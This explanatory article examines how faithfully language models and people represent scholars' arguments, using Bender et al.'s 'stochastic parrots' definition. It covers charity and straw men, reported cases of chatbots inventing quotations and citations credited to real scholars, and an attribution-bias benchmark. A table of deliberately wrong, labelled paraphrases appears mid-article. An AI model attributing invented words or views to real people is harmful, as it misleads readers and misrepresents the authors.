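# How faithfully language models represent a named scholar's arguments, especially criticism of AI

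## What it means to represent an author faithfully

A language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them what particular authors think, such as what Kant held about lying or why a certain linguist objects to chatbots. The person asking has usually not read the author, so the answer takes the place of reading the author. Critics of AI have a special stake in how good that answer is, because the companies that build the models are often the ones they criticise.

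Fidelity is how closely an account of an author's view matches what the author stated, whether or not the view is true. It is a matter of degree because every paraphrase leaves something out. An omission matters when the author's claim depended on what was left out.

One much-repeated sentence from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) shows most of the difficulties. The paper examines the risks of ever larger language models and how researchers could reduce them. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They describe a language model, whatever its output may look like, as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data. The system relies on "probabilistic information" about which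 forms tend to occur together, and works "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot. "Form" here means the visible side of language, the strings of letters, as opposed to what a person uses them to communicate. On their account, the training data contains only form.

A report of that definition can be accurate whether or not the definition is correct. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, quotes the words about meaning and calls the claim either irrelevant or "completely wrong in every detail". Gyges is very hostile to the claim but still reports it accurately. *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay on language models and historical research, disagrees more mildly. It quotes the text exactly, with page numbers, then objects that historians already find meaning that no single author intended in ruins, nursery rhymes and political trends.

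A faithful report keeps an author's claim even when it is out of date. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that an earlier paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller claims that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM". Language models now do such sums easily. A faithful account of the paper would still include the claim and the word "pure", since a defender might say that today's chatbots don't count because they have had further training. The correction belongs in a separate sentence, because a writer who silently changes the claim misrepresents Bender.

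Fidelity also doesn't require politeness. UCLA Library (2023), announcing a talk by Bender, summarized her as arguing that chatbots in the role of lawyer, therapist or journalist all "present unacceptable risks". Writing that Bender "urges caution" about robot therapists would misrepresent her position by softening it.

### Grounds for saying "she thinks"

An answer to "what does Bender think of chatbots?" also needs to specify a year. The claim in that announcement goes well beyond the 2021 definition, and circumstances had changed in between. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published an interview from October 2024 in which Bender recalls late 2020. People then mostly used language models as parts of larger systems, such as automatic transcription, where the model only ranked candidate strings of words. She and her co-authors on the 2021 paper felt they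 were on "thin ice" even writing about machine-made text. By 2023, ChatGPT was out and people were proposing robot lawyers.

In the interview, Bender explains that sheceased to find the noun "parrot" ideal for the metaphor, which was meant to make vivid that a model producing text handles only the form side of language. The noun led readers to think about the bird, which presumably has an inner life, and she says the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, would have been a better source. She also complains that people deeply invested in AI took up the phrase as "a sort of caricature of the argument", heard it as an insult to the systems, and then used it to insult other people. When Costello points out that models produce new sentences, she replies that "stochastic" covers this, because the words come out at random according to a probability distribution, so the parroting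 is not verbatim.

All of this is excellent evidence of what Bender said in October 2024, but weaker evidence of what four people meant in 2021. Bender says in the interview that she and her co-authors use the phrase to mean that a model has no inner life, though the 2021 definition doesn't mention inner lives. She also places the randomness in the model's output, while one of her co-authors, in a passage that the commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes, places it in stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training on randomly drawn batches of text. Both could be right. But the paper itself explains "stochastic" only in the clause about probabilistic information, so anyone who writes "the authors meant X by stochastic" is claiming more than the paper states.

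Even an author's own restatement should not be quoted as the original text. Bender's (2024) lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, cite the 2021 paper for the definition but leave out the clause on probabilities. Bender is free to shorten her own sentence, but anyone who copies the slide and dates its wording to 2021 misquotes her and her three co-authors.

A reader's inference is weaker evidence of an author's view than either the text or the interview, but it is acceptable if the reader identifies it as an inference. Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, goes through the parrot passage line by line. He interprets the idea as "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability", and immediately adds that this is probably narrower, or more permissive, than the original. He is right to add this caveat, because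 he includes accountability in the definition, while Bender et al. (2021) discuss text that enters conversations with nobody accountable for it only outside their definition. A chatbot that presented his sentence as "Bender's definition" would omit his caveat.

Salvaggio also notes that Bender and Mitchell each wrote an update on the metaphor in 2026, Mitchell's under a title that denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. The denial makes sense because the metaphor was about language models, which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) defined as systems trained on predicting strings. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, because people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces or generate text. So the popular summary "Bender says AI is a parrot" attributes to her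 a generalisation about a category she rejects.

Her vocabulary matters as well. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing computer systems by their function, treating people as the ones who act, and avoiding grand metaphors about cognition. In the 2024 interview, Bender objects to "hallucination", partly because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Someone summarizing her work could easily write "Bender warns that AI hallucinates", which uses two words she argues against, "AI" and "hallucinates".

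### Charity and its limits

Accounts of an author go wrong in three main ways. Misattribution means crediting a person with words, works or claims that are not theirs, or crediting their work to someone else. Invented quotations, discussed in the next section, are the crudest case. Flattening means leaving out what distinguishes an author's position, such as its scope, qualifications or disagreements with allies. Substitution means presenting a different argument, often an improved or softened one, as the author's own.

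People do all of this too. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, credits the parrot phrase to a group of researchers "including former Google AI scientist Timnit Gebru" and says they applied it to "today's AI speech systems". The writer singles out one of the four authors and changes what they were talking about.

Substitution is the hardest of these errors to notice because it looks like charity, which philosophers have long recommended. The principle of charity, named by Neil Wilson in 1959 and made famous by W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, is to choose the sensible reading of someone's words over the silly one. The 2021 passage needs some charity. It says that a model's training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Read literally, that is absurd, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners, and Salvaggio calls this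 the easy rebuttal. He then proposes that the data carries the surface of those exchanges and not the intent behind them. This charitable reading recovers the intended meaning from the paper's own words, since one page earlier the paper describes the training data as "only form".

In a neighbouring phrase, they deny that the generated text is grounded in "any model of the world". A reader impressed by current systems might find this indefensible and decide that the authors must have meant "any *complete* model of the world". Nothing in the passage supports "complete", so the reader has written a new claim rather than interpreted the original. A workable rule is that a charitable reading should rest on a line the author wrote, not on the reader's opinion of what is defensible.

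The familiar opposite of charity is the straw man, a bad version of someone's argument that a critic sets up to knock down. Distortion is the textbook form, but in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the philosophers Aikin and Casey (2014) describe two others. In the hollow man, the critic makes up a silly view and credits it to "some people". In the weak man, the critic refutes the weakest of the opponent's real arguments and treats the whole case as refuted. Their example of a weak man is someone who dismisses the local food movement after disproving that locally grown food saves fuel, even though the movement's members had offered several other reasons.

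A weak man is hard to detect by checking an account sentence by sentence, because every sentence in it can be accurate. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists what the parrots paper covered: environmental impact and environmental racism, financial costs and who they shut out of research, datasets full of dominant viewpoints with little documentation, and text generators that can reproduce oppression and mislead people. A summary that only quoted the parrot sentence, even perfectly, would omit most of that list and single out the claim that critics find easiest to attack. Gyges, who thinks the parrot claim is hopeless, grants that the paper "raises many valid concerns" about ethics.

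A steelman is the strongest version of an argument that someone restating it can build. It is a good tool for finding out what is true, because a position should be rejected only if its best version fails. Aikin and Casey accept this, and say that one may have to construct a robust opponent where none turns up. But they also describe a fault opposite to the straw man, which they call the iron man. In *OSSA Day 3*, a post on their blog, they describe it as "making others' views better than they actually are".

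Improving one side's argument in a dispute often misrepresents the other side. Aikin and Casey's best example is a 2012 television interview in which the journalist Lesley Stahl asked Congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises squared with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower when Reagan left office than when he entered it, which is a far better claim but not the one Cantor had made. Aikin and Casey point out that this substitution made Stahl's accurate question look confused.

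Aikin and Casey (2016) contrast this with a teacher whose student objects, clumsily, that nobody could choose principles of justice without knowing anything about themselves. The teacher restates this as a worry about how social relations make us who we are. They admit it would be a stretch to say the student meant that. Still, the student is present and learns how to put the point better, and nobody else's position suffers. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* goes on to treat the difference between good and bad iron-manning as a guide to the limits of open-mindedness.

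Most of Aikin and Casey's criteria for bad steelmanning concern wasting time and encouraging people who argue badly. Those worries are about unserious speakers and don't apply to a scholar with a considered position. Their worry about earlier critics does apply, because those critics seem to have attacked a straw man once someone improves the argument without saying so. Aikin and Casey do not stress a further difficulty, which is that the version of an argument that counts as "strongest" depends on what the restater already believes. Someone who thinks language models plainly understand a good deal will feel that moderating Bender's argument makes it stronger. A simple remedy is to introduce the revision with "a stronger version of her argument would be", so that the reader knows whose argument it is.

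In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a procedure for criticism that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic first restates the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they thank the critic and wish they had thought of putting it that way. Before criticising, the critic also lists points of agreement, especially the less obvious ones, and then mentions anything learned from the other person. The ideological Turing test is similar, and a critic passes it if people who hold a view take the critic's statement of it for one of their own. In the first step of Rapoport's procedure, the critic produces a statement the author did not make, but she can reject it if it misrepresents her. Bender has no such chance when a chatbot explains her work to a stranger.

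### One passage, four paraphrases

The sentences in this table are constructed illustrations. No model produced them, and three of the four are wrong on purpose.

| Version | Constructed paraphrase of the 2021 definition |
|---|---|
| Faithful | In 2021 Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote that a language model, however its output may look, haphazardly joins pieces of language from its training data, guided by how probably they combine and with no reference to meaning. |
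| Misattributed | In 2020 Bender and Koller wrote that a language model, however its output may look, haphazardly joins pieces of language from its training data, guided by how probably they combine and with no reference to meaning. |
| Flattened | In 2021 Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote that AI just repeats its training data. |
| Substituted | In 2021 Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote that a language model trained on text alone captures only part of what words mean, and that connecting it to images and live data would supply the rest. |

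The faithful version changes the wording and drops both the nickname and the word "vast", which Bender and colleagues applied to the training data. It keeps the authors, the year, what they were defining, the mechanism, their claim that a language model works without reference to meaning, and their warning that its output can make it seem otherwise.

The misattributed version changes only the names and the year. The mistake is easy to make because Bender and Koller did argue that a system that sees only form has no access to meaning, and the 2021 paper cites them for it. But the change credits Koller with a sentence he did not write and omits three of the people who wrote it. A reader who looks for the sentence in the earlier paper will not find it.

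The flattened version attributes the claim correctly but distorts it. It changes "a language model" to "AI" and joining by probability to repetition, and it leaves out meaning. This can produce an unintended straw man, which any new sentence from a chatbot would refute. Costello raised that objection in the interview, and Bender's reply depended on the word "stochastic", which this paraphrase omits.

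The substituted version has the right authors, year and subject, but it turns a flat denial into a matter of degree ("only part") and adds a remedy. Plenty of readers would find it more sensible than the original, and some would call it a steelman. It even has a little support in the 2021 paper, where Bender and her co-authors regret the research time not spent on "meaning capturing approaches". But they did not write it, and Bender has since dismissed a similar remedy. In her 2024 slides, she says of systems that fetch relevant documents for the model that papier-mâché made from good data "is still papier-mâché". The substitution also leaves Gyges in the same position as Stahl, because his attack on the words "without any reference to meaning" now seems to be aimed at something nobody said.

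### Where a model's account comes from

A model can produce any of these sentences in two ways. The first is recall from training, as when a user asks what Bender thinks and supplies no source. Training leaves the model with a very large set of numbers, its parameters, rather than stored texts it can look up. It can still reproduce some text exactly. Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got models to output personal details from their training data, the larger models more readily than the smaller ones. When a model can't reproduce a passage, it generates whatever is probable given the author's name, the topic and the question. This tends to produce errors of the Bender-and-Koller kind, which are wrong but highly plausible. A famous passage poses another problem because it is often paraphrased. The parrots paper had over 8,000 citations by the time of the interview,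 as well as popular retellings, so the training data probably holds many more loose versions of the definition than exact copies.

In the second route, a user or a search tool gives the model a source. The model can then copy the exact words, and anybody can compare the answer with them. Misattribution should be rarer here, but the model can still drop a qualifier or slide into the better-known version. The answer also depends on which text is supplied. A search for "stochastic parrot" may return Gyges or Salvaggio instead of the paper, and the model may then accurately describe that writer's argument instead of the paper's.

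Post-training affects both routes. Once a model can predict text, its developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, typically on sample conversations and on scores that people or other models give to its answers. This training shapes the model's manner, its values and how it follows instructions. Bender's slides describe the result as output that continues the input plausibly and is "likely to get high scores from human raters". But raters can like an answer that differs from what the author wrote. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation, and the same holds for an argument that someone has improved. A rater who hasn't read the 2021 paper could easily score the substituted paraphrase above the faithful one.

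## Reported cases of scholars given words they never wrote

Authors often catch false accounts of their views themselves. Emily Bender gives many interviews and doesn't always hear when they appear, so she occasionally searches for her own name on news aggregators. In early 2024 she found an article about Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 on Biharprabha, a news site in Patna, India. The article quoted her as saying that Meta "continues to struggle with addressing biases and misinformation within its AI models". She had no record of speaking to anyone at the site.

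Bender wrote to the editor, and The Quint's *AI Invents Quote From Real Person in Article by Bihar News Site* includes the reply. Abhishek Bharadwaj, the site's co-founder, said they had prompted Google's Gemini for a story about BlenderBot 3's latest blunder and that Gemini had misquoted her. The site removed the quotation and added a retraction at the bottom of the article. The byline had been "BP Staff", so readers could not tell that a language model had written any of it.

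According to Bharadwaj, nobody had asked Gemini to include Bender. It presumably did so because news stories about misbehaving chatbots tend to include a critic. Bender told The Quint that the quotation "didn't sound like something I'd say", though she could see why someone might think it did. Almost any critic of Meta could have made the complaint in the quotation. The quotation also contains the phrase "AI models", which is odd from a scholar who argues against calling these systems AI. The article introduced her as a "leading AI ethics researcher", but she is a professor of linguistics.

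In 2023 the magazine Futurism reported that an AI-generated article on the website Enlightened Mindset had falsely attributed a quotation to Reuben Binns, who studies machine learning and data protection at Oxford. Binns predicted that in a few years this would not be unusual for "anyone whose name is on the internet somewhere".

Kate Crawford, an AI scholar at the University of Southern California, learned of her case from a reporter working on a story about Lex Fridman, who hosts a popular podcast on AI and technology. The reporter had asked ChatGPT to name Fridman's biggest critics, and it named Crawford and made up sources in which she had supposedly criticised him. Marketplace's *Don’t be surprised by AI chatbots creating fake citations*, from spring 2023, credits her with the word "hallucitation" for such references. The reporter was still working on the story, so the error may not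 have been published.

Marketplace also spoke to Sarah Roberts, a professor of information studies at UCLA, who had asked ChatGPT for an annotated bibliography of her field. The titles sounded so plausible that she couldn't believe she had missed them, but when she looked for them, she found that none existed. A law professor fared much worse that spring, when ChatGPT put him on a list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that the paper never ran.

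### A book about truth

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a nonprofit called the Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is true. Within a week, a reporter asked him where some of his quotations came from. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections Times staff had reviewed. Rosenbaum took responsibility, called the errors an accident, and pointed out that his acknowledgements disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing.

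The people Rosenbaum quoted described quite different errors. He quoted Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, as writing that the most sophisticated language model "is like a mirror", polished but "ultimately empty behind the surface". She denied saying it and complained that ChatGPT made her sound stuffy. Meredith Broussard of New York University had said the words Rosenbaum credited to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, which he cited.

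Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, was given a quotation that was only partly his. He had used the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy", but not the continuation, in which falsehood serves "to displace truth as a societal value". The sentence still roughly represented his view. "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks," he told The New York Times.

The language model got both the words and the views of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett wrong. Rosenbaum quoted her as writing, in *How Emotions Are Made*, that "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth -- they're how we construct truth", and that young people's sense of what is true integrates "emotional and social signals". Neither sentence is in the book, and Barrett rejects what they claim. On her account, emotions aren't reactions at all, and no signal is emotional or social until the brain gives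 it that meaning. The first sentence sounds like her because "construct" is a word she characteristically uses, but a reader who trusted it would attribute to her a theory she denies.

In October, Rosenbaum (2026) reported in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations had failed checking. The manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He recalls that the early errors were easy to catch because a link led nowhere or a quotation had no source. The errors that survived read cleanly. By then, venues had cancelled events and a podcast had dropped an episode with him. He prepared a corrected edition and texted Swisher to confirm her new quotation.

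Rosenbaum also believes that AI "fixed" some genuine quotations during editing. This would explain McIntyre's quotation, which mixes real and invented words in one sentence. It explains Swisher's and Barrett's less well, since neither recognised an original that a tool could have altered. Only the chat records could show which tool did what, and at which stage.

In the same article, Rosenbaum also describes asking ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he prints the answer as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A chatbot's account of its maker's views needs as much checking as its account of Swisher's.

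### Taking off the quotation marks

McIntyre would have accepted his sentence as a paraphrase, but Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, excused quotations that had no source as paraphrase. He was a "Journalism and Society fellow" at the publisher Mediahuis, whose Irish division he had once run, and he wrote a newsletter on Substack. One of his posts discussed a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review on the future of journalism and included quotations attributed to eight commentators, academics and journalists.

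Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, could not find the quotations in the issue or anywhere else. He checked the rest of the newsletter and found fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. One of the eight people tells the story in her CJR column *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). She searched for an occasion on which she might have said something about "immersive knowledge", and Google's AI summary led her to someone else's speech.

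Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and then worked from the summaries. The passage the columnist quotes doesn't name the tools. He admitted putting words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases". The columnist answers that nobody could have paraphrased these words, because they did not exist. A paraphrase need only match a person's view, not her exact words, but an invented statement can fail to match even her view.

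Court opinions also have named authors, and lawyers often tell judges what earlier judges held. In January 2026, in a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief containing fictitious citations and fabricated quotations, which their opponents pointed out. The next day the plaintiffs' side admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the text without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Lori W. Will wrote in her order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), that in making the correction counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

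Her example is a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, which the corrected brief still cited for the principle that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". The decision exists, but it concerns someone's use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. Plaintiffs' counsel had nevertheless assured the court that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". A search for the case name would have confirmed that *Perconti* was real, but checking whether it supported the argument required reading the decision.

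*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. He had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense arguments. Brinsa reports that in November Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. That same month a New York state senator introduced a bill on judges' own use of fabricated authorities. The bill would cover materially false descriptions of real decisions as well as nonexistent ones.

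People have long attributed words to scholars who never wrote them, even without a language model. In May 2024 the journalist Pádraig Belton interviewed Bender for a BBC article on recipes written by chatbots. She explained how chatbots produce likely sequences of words, and then how an engineer might build a separate program for recipe ideas from a database that labels ingredients by type. In the published article she "does concede" that "more sophisticated AI" may one day help people to create recipes. A direct quotation follows, with an insertion in square brackets: "you have to have a well-defined research question [to give the AI]".

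In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) objects to how a journalist quoted her. The research question she had in mind belonged to the scientist or engineer designing the program, but a bracketed insertion in the quotation attributed it to "the AI", a thing she doesn't believe in. To the suggestion that she had conceded a point, she replied, "I concede nothing of the sort." She does not dispute the quoted words themselves, only what the journalist or his editor put around and between them. Her post gives one side of the story, but it includes a screenshot that shows the bracket.

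This is substitution as defined earlier, since a purpose-built program became a future AI. The change made Bender seem friendlier to AI than she is, whereas Gemini's invented quotation kept her hostile to Meta. With only one case of each, that difference could easily be chance. But the two cases do mean that a misquotation alone can't show what is peculiar to language models, because it has to be compared with what human writers do to the same author.

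### Scholars' names on work they didn't write

On 31 March 2026, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to say that an article in the journal had falsely cited her and five other scholars. The editor apologised and said the journal was retracting the article. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) treats the letter as news because editors so rarely send one. Richardson, who had already seen invented citations in her students' work, said, "I suspect that most hallucinated citations are never discovered".

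In November 2026 an investigation described whole papers, not just citations, falsely attributed to scholars. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, got a Google Scholar notification about a new article under his name, "Intelligence Systems Supporting Sustainable Global Development", in a journal he had never dealt with. The topic was plausible because he works on AI and sustainability, but to him the text looked AI-generated and had "no content".

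Asaf (2026), in *‘AI Slop’ Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names*, reports that Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. The company told him the article was gone, but it was still online under another person's name, and two days later under a third. Said found two more journals with the same editor in chief. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford, and Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The owners registered all three web addresses in 2026, yet the sites display archives going back several years. The journals also advertise publication fees.

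This case is weaker evidence about language models than it looks. A model may well have written the papers, but a person probably put Said's name on one and then replaced it with two other names, so the model didn't need to know anything about Said. The papers could still do harm later. If a search tool retrieved one of them for a question about Russell, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, a model could summarise the paper perfectly and still attribute to him arguments he never made.

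### Grammarly's simulated experts

In August 2025 Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, launched Expert Review, which gave subscribers comments on their drafts under the names of real writers and scholars. Unlike in the cases above, there was no supposed original that someone could look for and fail to find. The names included Stephen King, Steven Pinker, Kara Swisher and the late bell hooks. Grammarly had not asked the living ones for permission.

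Julia Angwin, a journalist who reports on technology and privacy, sued Grammarly's parent company in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). Her complaint describes how Grammarly presented writing suggestions under her name. A subscriber who paid $12 a month uploaded a text. Grammarly displayed messages saying that it was reading the text and "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Comments under her name, such as "Lead with personal stake" or "Sharpen the opening", appeared next to specific passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her and a button that inserted sample text into the draft.

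Most of this was bland, but Angwin describes a worse suggestion in her newsletter post *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026). The draft was a news article about hospital websites that passed sensitive health information to Facebook. Grammarly suggested, under her name, replacing its first sentence with a scene about "Laura, a patient searching for relief from a chronic condition". Laura did not exist, so Angwin, an investigative reporter, appeared to be advising a colleague to make up a patient.

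Fidelity is harder to judge here than for a quotation, because Angwin had never seen the draft and had stated no opinion of it to compare with Grammarly's advice. The closest test is whether the advice follows from her published work. In the complaint, she argues that Grammarly inferred from her work what she would advise, and that these inferences may be mistaken about her writing or about when she would use a given style. They were plainly mistaken in the case of the invented patient. "Sharpen the opening" would be hard to call wrong, since nearly every editor would say it, but it is flattening because it puts Angwin's name on advice that has nothing of hers in it.

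*Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces Grammarly's disclaimer, which said that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and indicated no affiliation or endorsement. One commenter there, J.W. Brewer, thinks that "inspired by X" conventionally signals that X did not authorise something, as in films "inspired by" a true story. Another replies that Grammarly was attaching specific pieces of advice to specific authors, which seems right about how the feature looked on the screen, with a name beside each comment. The philosopher John Kaag called the company's position "just garbage" in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Kaag has his own chatbot about Thoreau's *Walden*, for a company called Rebind. He recorded 30 hours of commentary for it, and it gives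 readers his words verbatim.

Casey Newton, another journalist on the list, wrote about the feature on 9 March 2026, which is how Angwin found out. On 11 March Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced that the company was disabling it. He acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt that it "misrepresented their voices". Angwin sued the same day. Mehrotra apologised for the feature, said few people had used it, and called the legal claims baseless. He later defended it as a way of crediting sources, according to Particle.news' *Grammarly CEO Defends Scrapped ‘Expert Review’ as Attribution, Not Impersonation*. But the made-up patient does not appear in anything Angwin wrote, so attributing it to Angwin did not credit a source.

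She is suing under New York and California right-of-publicity laws, which forbid the commercial use of a person's name without consent, and for unjust enrichment. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without permission, at least hundreds of people by her estimate. Her claims would stand even if every comment had been exactly what she would have said, so a victory would establish that Grammarly needed consent, but not how well it imitated anyone. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court in Manhattan. Law360's page for *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the filing on 11 March 2026 but no ruling.

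### Which errors come to light

These cases show that language models attribute to real scholars words they never wrote, and that the false quotations can get past editors, lawyers and a former editor in chief. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the times a chatbot was asked for Barrett's view of emotion and got it right. The closest thing to a rate is Vandermeersch's 15 posts out of 53, or 28%, which reflects one man's way of working. Rosenbaum's 26 failures come from a book with more than 400 citations, but many citations have no quotation attached, so dividing one by the other would mean little. Controlled tests, where the researcher fixes the questions in advance, do yield error rates. The cases also involve tools of different ages. ChatGPT's answer about Crawford dates from the spring of 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

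The people in these cases are also a skewed sample. Bender searches for her own name and recognized the fabrication at once. Said had an alert set up. Binns and Crawford study AI, while Swisher, Angwin and the columnist at the review work in the press and had somewhere to publish. Suppose that models misquote 50 out of every 1,000 scholars in both AI and medieval history. If one in five of the misquoted AI scholars notices and goes public, but only one in fifty of the historians does, newspapers will carry ten stories about AI scholars and one about a historian. A reader judging by those stories would think that models misquote AI scholars ten times as often, even though the rates are the same.

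The choice of topic has the same effect. Someone who uses a chatbot to help write about AI will want to quote people who write about AI, so those people have more chances to be misquoted. A list of cases therefore can't show whether critics of AI fare worse than other authors without a comparison between the two groups.

Quotations are also over-represented among the reported errors because they are the easiest kind to check. Van den Bos could search for a string of words and find that it existed nowhere, while the Delaware lawyers' opponents had to read the decisions. When a chatbot tells a student in a private conversation that Bender thinks AI needs better training data, a search for Bender's name won't find the error.

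## Tests of whether models credit the right author

Bender and Rosenbaum's sources found out about the invented quotations attributed to them because somebody happened to check. In a controlled test, researchers start with quotations or references whose authors they know, so they can count every wrong answer, including those nobody would have noticed otherwise.

### How a wrong name gets attached

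When someone asks a chatbot where Emily Bender argued that language models don't understand language, without supplying a source, her name in the question affects the answer. It appeared in the training data near words such as "form", "meaning" and "parrot", and near the names of some co-authors, so it makes all of these more probable.

The model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece only has to be probable given the question and the answer so far. After "Bender and", both "Koller" and "Gebru" are likely, and whichever comes out gets the credit. The model keeps no copy of the paper, so nothing checks the finished sentence against it.

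Models sometimes decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* found patterns of activity inside language models that track whether they can recall facts about a named person or thing. Strengthening these patterns could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. But a model can recognise a name without knowing what that person wrote. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper in his field that other people had written. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher. Scholars like Bender may therefore be at particular risk of misattribution, since a model will recognise her name but can't reproduce most of her sentences.

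### Quotations without their authors

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the reverse by asking models to name a quotation's author. Their benchmark, AttriBench, draws on quotations of 5 to 30 words from a collection of 500,000. The authors in the collection are 82% white and 64% male, and the white men are also the most famous on average, so a raw comparison would mix up the effects of fame, race and gender.

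To separate the effect of fame from those of race and gender, the researchers measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name, on a logarithmic scale. They matched each Black woman in the collection with a Black man, a white woman and a white man who had similar numbers of results, then drew the same number of quotations from each of the four. This produced 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, with an average fame of roughly 100,000 results in every group. A second set of 7,656 quotations matches Black, white, Asian and Latino authors without regard to gender. Most of the race labels came from two language models that had to agree, and a manual check of 200 authors found two with wrong labels.

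They tested eleven models: GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-5, Llama 4 Maverick, two Qwen models and the much older Mixtral 8x7B. A direct prompt asked who wrote the quotation. An indirect prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which it was written, without asking for the author's name. They ran each prompt once with the quotation alone and once with five quotation-and-author pairs that included the right answer.

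With the direct prompt and no help, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations in the race-and-gender set, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. Several models, including Llama 4 Maverick, stayed under 10%. These scores understate the models' ability because the quotations are obscure. By Google's count, a typical one appears alongside its author's name on only thirty-odd web pages. The models also had to answer in one sentence, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Accuracy rose steadily with fame, so a model would presumably do much better on the parrot sentence, which has thousands of citations.

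GPT-5.1 was ahead of Kimi K2.5 when asked directly, but with the indirect prompt it fell to 13.0%, behind Kimi K2.5 at 16.4%. Berman and colleagues use the term "suppression" for cases where a model can identify an author but leaves the name out. For example, GPT-5.1 identified the novelist Alice Walker when asked directly, but omitted her when asked about the context of the same quotation. The table gives the percentage of answers to the indirect prompt that named no author.

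| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.8 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 42.1 |

Accuracy shows the same pattern. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group in that set, and least accurate for Black women. Nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for white authors as for either Latino or Asian authors.

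The cause is unclear. For a subset of the quotations, the researchers checked whether white men's names appear with their exact words on the web more often than other authors' names do, and found little difference between the groups. Google results are an imperfect measure of fame because an author who shares a name with many other people will look more famous than she is. If that happens more to Asian and Latino authors, it would explain part of their gap. Counting names in Dolma, a large open collection of training text, gave similar fame rankings but has the same weakness.

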